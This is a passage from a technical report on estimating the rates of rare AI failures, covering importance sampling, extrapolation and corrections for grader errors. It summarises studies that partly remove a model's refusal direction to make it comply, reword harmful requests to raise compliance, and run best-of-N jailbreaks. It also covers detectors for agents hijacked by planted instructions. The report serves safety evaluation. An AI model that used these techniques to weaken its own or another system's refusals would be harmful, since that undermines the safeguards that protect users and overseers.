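9. Calculate the weighted rate and an interval that suits small counts.

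If the failure is so rare that even a good detector finds too few cases, the team needs methods that steer the model's outputs towards the failure and then correct the estimate for the steering. To check whether a fix has worked, the team can repeat the measurement with the same definition and grader. Dobi and colleagues calculate that Pinterest, which labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in the three policy areas they describe, can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a weekly average.

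The published rate should come with enough detail for a reader to recalculate it. For invented court rulings, that might look like this:

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Case definition | The reply presents a ruling as real, and a named legal database has no such ruling |
| Grader | The name and version of the model, its instructions, and its error rates on replies checked by people |
| Target population | All replies by one model version in the public chat service in March, except those to employees |
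| Sampling plan | Every reply had the same chance of selection, 1 in 200 |
| Counts | 500,000 replies drawn, 499,200 graded, 104 failures |
| Rate | 20.8 per 100,000 replies (95% interval 17.2 to 25.2) |
| How the failure came to light | A user's complaint, followed by 200 similar prompts, of which 60 failed; none of these count towards the rate |

The 800 replies without a verdict are only 0.16% of the sample, but they outnumber the failures by almost eight to one. If all of them were failures, the rate would be 181 per 100,000. These replies may well include a higher share of failures than the replies with verdicts because, as Liu points out, a positive case can take longer to verify. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing before calculating the rate. For a failure this rare, the number missing has to be small compared with the 104 failures.

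## How can a failure be measured when it is too rare to appear in a sample?

A failure that occurs once in ten million turns would appear about 100 times in a billion, and few teams can grade a billion turns. The team may also have seen too few cases to build a detector. The remaining options are to make the failure more common on purpose or to extrapolate from near misses, and then calculate the real rate from the results.

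Which of these methods works depends on whether the output or the prompt is rare. A diffuse failure is a rare output that has the same small chance of occurring on every prompt, so a team can study it on any prompt by altering the model. A concentrated failure always occurs, but only on a few rare prompts, and altering the model doesn't make those prompts arrive more often.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

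For rare outputs, the standard tool is importance sampling. The team draws replies from an altered model that fails often, and gives each failure a weight, which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. For a fixed prompt, with $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ the probabilities of reply $y$ under the real and altered models, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ draws is

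$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim q$$

This method applies to replies the same weighting that corrects an uneven sample of real turns. It suits language models because a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, so anyone with access to both models can calculate the weights exactly.

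Suppose, for simplicity, that a chatbot can invent a court ruling in only two possible replies. In one, with probability 2 in 100,000, it supplies the ruling straight away. In the other, with probability 8 in 100,000, it first warns that it may be wrong. The elicitation probability is the sum, 10 in 100,000.

An altered model that invents rulings straight away 10% of the time and after a warning 40% of the time has raised both by a factor of 5,000. Every failure then has a weight of 0.0002. In 1,000 draws the team should see about 500 failures, which gives

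$$\frac{500 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001$$

or 10 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 10 million replies for the same precision.

### When the altered model misses a way of failing

A different altered model might invent a ruling straight away in half its replies, but do so after a warning in only one reply in 100,000. It would fail just as often as the first altered model. A ruling invented straight away would have a weight of 0.00004, and one invented after a warning would have a weight of 8.

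| 1,000 draws from the second altered model | Chance | Estimate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No ruling after a warning | 99% | 2 |
| One ruling after a warning | 1% | 802 |
| Average over many repetitions | | 10 |

The estimate is right on average, but 99 teams in 100 would get a figure five times too low. They would have no reason to doubt it, because they would have seen about 500 failures, all with the same weight, and the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 1.9 to 2.1 in 100,000.

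Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate in a way that shows what went wrong. If $\mu$ is the true probability and $r$ is the altered model's failure rate, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the mix of failures under the altered model departs from the real mix. It is zero for the first altered model and about 32,000 for the second, whose true standard error is therefore eight times the quantity being estimated. Sampling the real model directly would have been more precise. But the team can't see this, because calculating $\chi^2$ from its draws requires having drawn the failures that the altered model hardly ever writes. A high failure rate and even-looking weights are no proof that the estimate is sound.

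### From random inputs to harmful requests

Early work on language models put the randomness in the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew the tokens of each input independently from a distribution they had defined, and asked how often a small model would rank a given token first. They ran the model at a temperature of zero, so each input always produced the same output, according to *Low probability estimation in language models*, a post on the work.

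Two ways to estimate the probability of a rare token are importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that lead to the token, and extrapolation from the model's internal activity. The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe one form of extrapolation, which splits each sampled vector of token scores into two parts, recombines every first part with every second part, and counts how often the rare token would score highest. A thousand samples give a million combinations, but the count is reliable only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did best in tests comparing these methods.

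*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies whole replies to real requests. It tests five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B picked its most likely token at every step, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

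To build the altered model, they compared the real model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. Removing more of it makes failures more common but less like those of the real model. They therefore also blended the altered model's token probabilities with the real model's, or let the real model take over after the first few tokens. They chose the settings by running a search on a tenth of the requests.

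With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. At that rate, 500 direct draws would contain a failure only about 5% of the time.

The check is weak for the rarest failures. Direct counts from 10,000 draws can't confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with no failures in the direct count. Leaving those requests out also biases the direct estimates upward. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if it happens to fail at least once, and its direct estimate is then at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.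 That estimate could be correct, or it could be too low because the altered model may not have produced the kind of failure most common in Phi-4.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of complying rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, but chance can hardly explain a factor of 200,000, and direct sampling from the top rewordings produced harmful replies sooner. An exact elicitation probability for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model complies with people who make that request.

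### Training the altered model

Angell and colleagues tuned their altered model using examples of the failure, but there may be none to use if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training the altered model on a stand-in signal. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command, whether or not it has the permissions. Training raises the signal while penalising departures from the real model, and the penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. If the signal is also high for harmless replies, the main effect is that more draws are wasted. If it misses some ways of failing, the estimate has the same error as in the second court-ruling example, which the penalty can't correct.

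They tested the method, iterative unalignment, on events whose true probability they could calculate, mostly the appearance of a given word in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". For these events, one can add up the model's probability of writing the word at each step, until it appears, and average the sums over ordinary continuations. This gives an accurate answer even if the word never appears in the sample. (A team whose case definition is a single word, such as "goblin", could use this shortcut and skip importance sampling altogether.)

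For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token continuations by GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 draws to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each altered model took another 38,400 draws, and the method cut total computing time by a factor of about 950.

For more common events, the training takes more computing time than it saves. When the event was three words appearing in a set order, the method used about 59 times as much computing time as direct sampling at a probability of 1 in 400, and the two needed equal time at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. The method also did less well when the three words could appear in any order, which gives the event more ways to occur.

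Yang and colleagues tested a rival method on the same kind of event. They used the sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which offers a general framework for studying rare outputs. The sampler repeatedly makes small changes to a reply to raise its score. It worked for moderately rare words but found no cases of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The tests of iterative unalignment show that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion under good conditions, which included small models, short outputs and a signal closely tied to the event.

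### Reading the rate off a line

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in several altered models and extrapolate to the real one. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. As the blend moved towards the real model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line. They extended that line to estimate the real model's rate.

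They tested this on harmful requests that the real model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries, and it did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. This tests whether the method ranks requests correctly, which is easier than getting each rate right. The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline drew from the version that never refuses, without the tuning Angell and colleagues used to keep the altered model close to the real one.

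Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model trained to avoid a failure. Their opening example is Qwen3-8B, trained to write comparisons of two secret codes that take the same time whatever the codes are. It fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose timing can leak information. Two thousand replies from each version of the model usually contain no failures, so they can't show whether the training helped.

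The training itself provides the direction in which to alter the model. Let $p_M$ be the token probabilities before training and $p_N$ those after it. The family of altered models is

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the trained model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before training, and positive values reverse the training and go beyond it. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate at four values between 3 and 4.5, fitted a straight line to its logarithm, and extended the line to 0 and −1. The result was within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both versions. It took 4,096 replies, about 87 times fewer than the direct counts, though they attribute part of the accuracy to luck.

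The full method, ALE, needs graded replies at only one value of $\alpha$. An ungraded scan first measures how far each altered model has moved from the original, which helps to find a value where failures are common but the line has not yet started to bend. The team then grades a single batch there. The failures in that batch give the slope of the line as well as its height, because

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)\ \Big|\ y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

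The slope is the average rate at which the failing replies become more likely as $\alpha$ rises, and each reply's rate is computed from its token probabilities.

In the opening example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed at $\alpha = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the trained model, 5.5 steps away, would be $0.121 \times e^{-1.6 \times 5.5}$, or 1.8 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would give 0.8 in 100,000. Over that distance, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate, and a bend in the line could too.

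Across 41 rates with direct counts to compare against, 37 of the ALE estimates were within a factor of three. The same graded batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two approaches. These are five of their results for longer pieces of code, where a failure can take several forms:

| Share of real failures whose code also appeared in the altered batch | Direct count per 100,000 | ALE ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
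|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

The first row shows the problem from the court-ruling example in real data. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.008 to 0.02. ALE works better when the altered model misses some forms of the failure, because it doesn't depend on sampling every form, but its estimate in the second row was still eight times too low. When coverage is nearly complete, importance sampling is usually closer. A team can't use the first column to choose between the methods, because calculating it requires the direct count that the team was trying to avoid.

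A large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning that requires no extra work. ALE mainly saves grading. On shorter pieces of code, it used 14,300 graded replies, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a tuned altered model, but the two methods generated a similar total number of replies. All the evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short code.

### How well do altered models cover the real failures?

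In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured coverage with enough samples to allow direct comparison. They sampled 50 million replies from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, and searched them for seven easily recognised behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

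An altered model has to show the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies. It then gets a coverage score, which is the average over real cases of

$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the reply among real cases}}{\text{probability of the reply among the altered model's cases}}$$

with each term capped at 50. A second score reverses the comparison and penalises cases that the real model would hardly ever write. Zero is perfect on both.

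No method reproduced the real failure faithfully in few model runs. For swearing in reply to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", the best of a set of written instructions took 19,000 runs to find and scored 25.1 for coverage. Steering the model's internal activity took 33,000 runs and scored 50.0, and its sample reply was mostly gibberish. Training the model on real cases scored best, at 3.1, but took 3.7 million runs. The real probability was 5.6 in 100,000, so about 1.8 million ordinary replies would have contained 100 cases. That is enough to estimate the rate directly, with about half as many runs as the training took.

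A coverage score of 25 means that a typical real case is tens of billions of times less likely among the altered model's cases than among real ones. Importance sampling depends on these ratios, and Xun and colleagues found that altered models with better scores gave more accurate estimates of the probability.

These results look worse for steering than those of Angell and colleagues. One likely reason is that a single internal direction controls much of a model's tendency to refuse, while no such direction exists for swearing or goblins. Angell and colleagues also switched back to the real model or blended it with the steered one. When Xun and colleagues tried something similar, it improved both scores for every method they combined it with. Drawing from a mixture of instructions also improved coverage without making the cases less realistic.

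Long replies are harder still, because the weight is a product over tokens. If each token is 10% more likely under the altered model, a 50-token reply is about 117 times more likely and a 500-token reply about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times more likely. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that needed a model as grader and allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than an agent writes in hours of work. Every method they tried did worse on these two behaviours, even though both occurred more than once in 5,000 replies.

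### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

For failures that are rare over prompts, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample. To forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of prompts, they convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line $a\psi + b$ at the top end. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

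$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

with $a$ negative, so $Q(n)$ rises towards 1 as $n$ grows. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula says it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts in which nothing failed could thus give warning of a prompt that fails once in 60 tries.

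Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances, then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small subset. With a subset of 900 questions, 86% of their forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 questions were within a factor of ten. Across all the subset sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some errors were very large, so the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

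Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because it takes a single calculation. A model can give the same information in many other sentences, so this understates the elicitation probability. In a smaller test with sampled replies, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities instead. They estimated these probabilities for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst-query risk among the remaining 70% quite well, but that set was only about twice as large.

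Of the three measures of risk, only aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once) can be converted to prevalence. For $n$ prompts drawn at random from the target population, its average value is $1 - (1-\pi)^n$, which can be solved for the prevalence $\pi$. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### If the prompts come from a search

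The method assumes that test prompts and prompts in later use come from the same source. In the misuse tests, that source was an automated red teamer, so the forecasts describe the results of 90,000 more questions from the same red teamer and don't directly apply to questions from ordinary users.

In the chatbot example, where the failure has a prevalence of 0.02%, prompts like the team's 200 make up one turn in 1,500. If the team wrote 900 such prompts and forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast would apply to the 90,000 prompts of this kind that arrive in 135 million turns of real use. Anyone who applied it to 90,000 ordinary turns would expect the worst prompt 1,500 times too soon. If the testers had also improved their prompts in response to earlier failures, the prompts would not all come from the same distribution, and the straight-line forecast would not be justified even for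 the search itself.

Forecasts can still help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options' true results differed by a factor of more than 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

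A random sample of real use satisfies the assumption about sources, but it may contain no tail to extrapolate. If a failure is fully concentrated, so that it always occurs on 0.02% of prompts and never on the rest, a random sample of 900 prompts has an 84% chance of including none of the bad ones. Every elicitation probability in that sample would be zero. Tail extrapolation works when risk rises gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones, so it can't predict a separate group of bad prompts unlike any in the sample.

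### Getting from one prompt to prevalence

A team can combine the two kinds of method by drawing $m$ prompts at random from real use, estimating the elicitation probability of each with an altered model, and averaging the results. This removes most of the uncertainty that comes from the model's randomness. For a fully diffuse failure with a probability of one in ten million, 200 prompts with 500 draws each might be enough, for a total of 100,000 replies instead of a billion.

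Measuring each elicitation probability accurately doesn't remove the uncertainty about which prompts people send. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10% and the rest have one in a million, the prevalence is about 0.1%. A sample of 100 prompts would include none of the 10% prompts 37% of the time, and the estimated prevalence would then be a thousand times too low. Such large differences between prompts seem to be common. Xun and colleagues used 20 short opening messages chosen at random from WildChat, and a request for a story about Godzilla led to goblins at least 79 times as often as 12 of the others did.

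| Method | What must hold | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over replies (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | The altered model often writes every form of the failure that matters | How elicitation probabilities vary over the prompts people send |
| Extrapolation along altered models (Pernice and Aranguri; ALE) | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line down to the real model | The same |
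| Extrapolation over prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts come at random from the target population, and risk rises smoothly towards the worst ones | Kinds of prompt that the sample doesn't hint at, and later changes in use |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The probability of every input is known | How far those inputs resemble real use |

Wu and Hilton could weight their inputs because they had written the formula that produced them. Nobody has such a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Angell and colleagues and Xun and colleagues mention that a model imitating users could supply one, but the result would be the failure's prevalence among imitation users. For a company with logs, oversampling suspicious real turns is safer when the failure is rare mainly because the prompts that trigger it are rare. An altered model is more useful when the same prompt fails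 only once in a very large number of tries.

Before relying on an altered model to estimate the rate of a rare failure, a team can test the method on a more common one. It could widen the case definition until the failure is common enough to measure in a direct sample, estimate the rate both from that sample and with the altered model, and compare the results. Agreement doesn't prove that the estimate for the narrower failure is right, but a large disagreement would be a good reason not to publish that estimate.

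## How do grading mistakes distort a small rate?

The estimates so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. When a failure is rare, even a grader that is almost always right can make the measured rate many times too high, because nearly all the outputs are good and the grader could mistakenly label any of them a failure.

### Why most flags can be false

A grader's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags. Its specificity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its false-positive rate is one minus its specificity. Its positive predictive value, called precision in machine learning, is the share of its flags that are real failures.

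Suppose the failure occurs in 20 of every 100,000 turns, and a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good turns.

| | Failures | Good turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 500 | 518 |
| Passed | 2 | 99,480 | 99,482 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The grader judges about 99.5% of turns correctly, but the flagged rate is 26 times the prevalence and only 3.5% of the flags are real. Grading more turns would narrow the interval but leave the flagged rate at 518 per 100,000.

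With $\pi$ for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{Se}\,\pi}{\text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.018%, or 18 per 100,000, for half the flags here to be real. Missed failures distort the estimate much less. A grader that misses 10% of failures lowers the estimate by 10% however rare the failure is, whereas the relative error from false positives grows as the failure gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's grader mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a set level.

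Tools that check for invented references have this problem at much higher base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, estimates that if 2% of references were fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. At rates of 1% to 2%, even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each fabricated reference it caught.

Test sets often make the problem hard to see because they contain so many failures. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied programs that detect when planted instructions have taken over an AI agent. In the 11 evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. A detector they trained scored a random attack above a random normal session 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were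 real. With the same error rates, about 80% of its alerts would have been real if half the sessions had been attacks.

A grader's false-positive rate can be much lower than 0.5%. A grader can't wrongly flag more turns than it flags in total, so a very low flagged rate limits the false-positive rate. In OpenAI's deployment study, the grader flagged 3.7 per 100,000 turns for self-harm, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.004% of good turns, but we can't tell from this limit how many of the flagged turns were real failures.

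### Correcting the flagged rate

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for graders. The flagged rate $q$ combines the failures that the grader catches with the good turns that it wrongly flags:

$$q = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

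In the example, the corrected rate is $(0.005179 + 0.995 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.995 - 1)$, or 20 per 100,000. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if the denominator is zero, because the grader then flags good outputs as often as failures and its verdicts carry no information.

The correction is exact if the error rates are known exactly, but a team has to estimate them. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, and for a rare failure these are nearly equal. A tiny error in one of them therefore changes the answer completely:

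| False-positive rate used in the correction | Corrected prevalence per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.48% | 42 |
| 0.49% | 31 |
| 0.50% (correct) | 20 |
| 0.51% | 9 |
| 0.52% | −2 |

If people had checked the grader on 2,000 good turns and found 10 false flags, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from 0.27% to 0.92%. The corrected prevalence could then range from −449 to 274 per 100,000. Reducing the error to 20% would take human labels on more than 15 million good turns. People could reach the same precision without a grader by reading 500,000 random turns.

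Negative estimates are common. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, raised the problem for COVID-19 surveys and criticised the usual correction because it treats the test's accuracy as known. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a model that graded whether recommended items were in a catalogue. On film data, where the grader's specificity was estimated from three human labels, three of the four corrected rates were negative.

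Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. Its grader caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, so any flagged rate below 3.2% is corrected to zero. This is reasonable for something common, but such a grader can't measure a prevalence of 0.02%. Setting negative estimates to zero while keeping the ones that are too high also biases the average upwards.

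Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 97% of the flagged rate, so the team badly needs a correction but can't get a stable one from this formula.

### Searches that find the grader's mistakes

False flags tend to cluster, just as failures do. Suppose users ask for a fictional court ruling in 1% of turns, and the grader wrongly flags 40% of the replies to those requests and 0.1% of good replies elsewhere. Its average false-positive rate is still 0.5%, but about 400 of the 518 flags in every 100,000 turns now come from requests for fictional rulings.

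A team that picked a flag at random and wrote similar prompts would have a 77% chance of writing requests for fiction. In that case, it would measure a failure rate of about 40%, even though the case definition explicitly allows fictional rulings. New runs and new prompts of the same kind would give about 40% again. The team would discover the mistake only if someone read the flagged replies.

Repeated attempts increase the distortion from grading mistakes. If a model never complies with a request but the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of its replies, the chance of at least one flag in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or 99.3%. An automated attack that stops at the first flag would almost always count as a success.

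*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how much grading mistakes matter for jailbreaks. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and had people label more than 6,400 replies that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. One attack, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a grader rates most harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, which raises the chance that at least one is actually harmful.

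The paper also reports that four other graders did little better than a coin flip on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The graders would probably do better on all the replies that the attacks produced. People labelled only replies that the first grader had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right. For the same reason, we can't tell from the data how many harmful replies the first grader missed.

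### Testing the grader on the wrong cases

Developers often write a grader's instructions using the failures the search found, then test the grader on those same failures. Suppose the search found invented rulings only in housing disputes, and the grader catches 95% of those but only 30% of invented rulings on other subjects. If one failure in 20 concerns housing, the grader's sensitivity across all failures is about 33%. If the true rate is 20 failures per 100,000, a team that corrected for a sensitivity of 95% would report 7 per 100,000, even with no false flags.

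Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case of low sensitivity in an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one set of simulated conversations, the automated check that could block a release caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found. In another set of 100, it flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated failure rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity.

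The grader model had detected many of the defects. Its scoring sheet had no category for shopping cart or order confirmation mistakes, so the model filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The check that could block a release didn't use those scores anyway, only crashes and a few fixed rules. A team therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline that produces its failure counts, not just of the model inside it.

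A grader's sensitivity and specificity depend on which failures and which good outputs are in the validation set, though not directly on how many failures it contains. The grader in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, with a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. Those figures imply that 96 of the 200 were failures and the grader wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104, or 16%. If only 0.02% of responses were failures and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. The false-positive rate is probably much lower on ordinary chat, most of which is obviously harmless, but we can't tell how much lower from these 200 responses.

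An unrepresentative validation set can make the corrected rate too low or too high. If the good turns in the set were mostly near misses from the search, the team might measure a false-positive rate of 2% instead of 0.5%, and the corrected prevalence would be −1.7%. If the good turns were unusually easy to grade and the measured rate was 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 465 per 100,000. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved their detector's precision from 3.9% to 11.7%, with the attack rate held at 2%.

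A grader's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The correction made the comparison worse because the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's.

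Fiedler recommends measuring a grader's error rates separately for each model and reporting $\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$, with a low value as a warning. This is good advice for common outcomes, but when failures are rare, a high value doesn't ensure a useful estimate. The corrected rate in the running example is useless even though the grader's value is 0.895, which looks excellent.

### Using human labels well

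The most direct remedy is stratified sampling with the grader as the detector. People check random samples of both flagged and unflagged turns, so the team doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. Out of 500,000 turns, the grader would flag about 2,590, and checking all of those by hand would remove nearly all of the 26-fold error. Finding the failures the grader missed is much harder, because they make up only 2 in 100,000 of the unflagged turns.

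Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a grader. People label $m$ turns drawn at random, and the team subtracts the grader's average error on those turns from its flagged rate on the full sample. With $\hat{Y}_j$ for the grader's verdict on turn $j$ and $Y_j$ for the human label (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

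In the example, flags exceed failures by 498 per 100,000 on average, and subtracting this from 518 leaves 20. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased and that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a number $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the grader is uninformative, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

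The formulas give these standard errors for the running example, if the grader has processed 500,000 turns and people can label 5,000 of them:

| Method | Standard error per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from 5,000 random turns | 112 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 5,000 random turns | 100 |
| Human labels on 5,000 random turns, grader ignored | 20 |
| PPI++, 5,000 random turns | 20 |
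| Human labels on 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged turns | 8 |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference is five times less precise than ignoring the grader, because it estimates the average error from only about 25 false flags. PPI++ avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.035, but the grader then adds almost no precision. The grader is far more useful for choosing which turns people should read. But 92% of the time, the 4,000 unflagged turns would contain no failures, and the calculated error would then leave out any failures the grader misses.

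Prediction-powered inference also needs human labels from the same population as the rate. On a validation set of 500 failures and 500 good turns, this grader would flag about 48 fewer turns than there were failures. The formula would add that gap, 4.8 percentage points, to the flagged rate of 0.5% and give a prevalence of 5.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a validation set with a different failure rate, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the population being measured. That is a strong assumption when the validation set is rich in failures collected by a search.

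*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a third approach, which estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together under constraints. For a rare failure, such constraints would help only if they determined the false-positive rate to within a few per 100,000.

Whichever method a team uses, the interval has to include the uncertainty about the grader. For the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the variance is approximately

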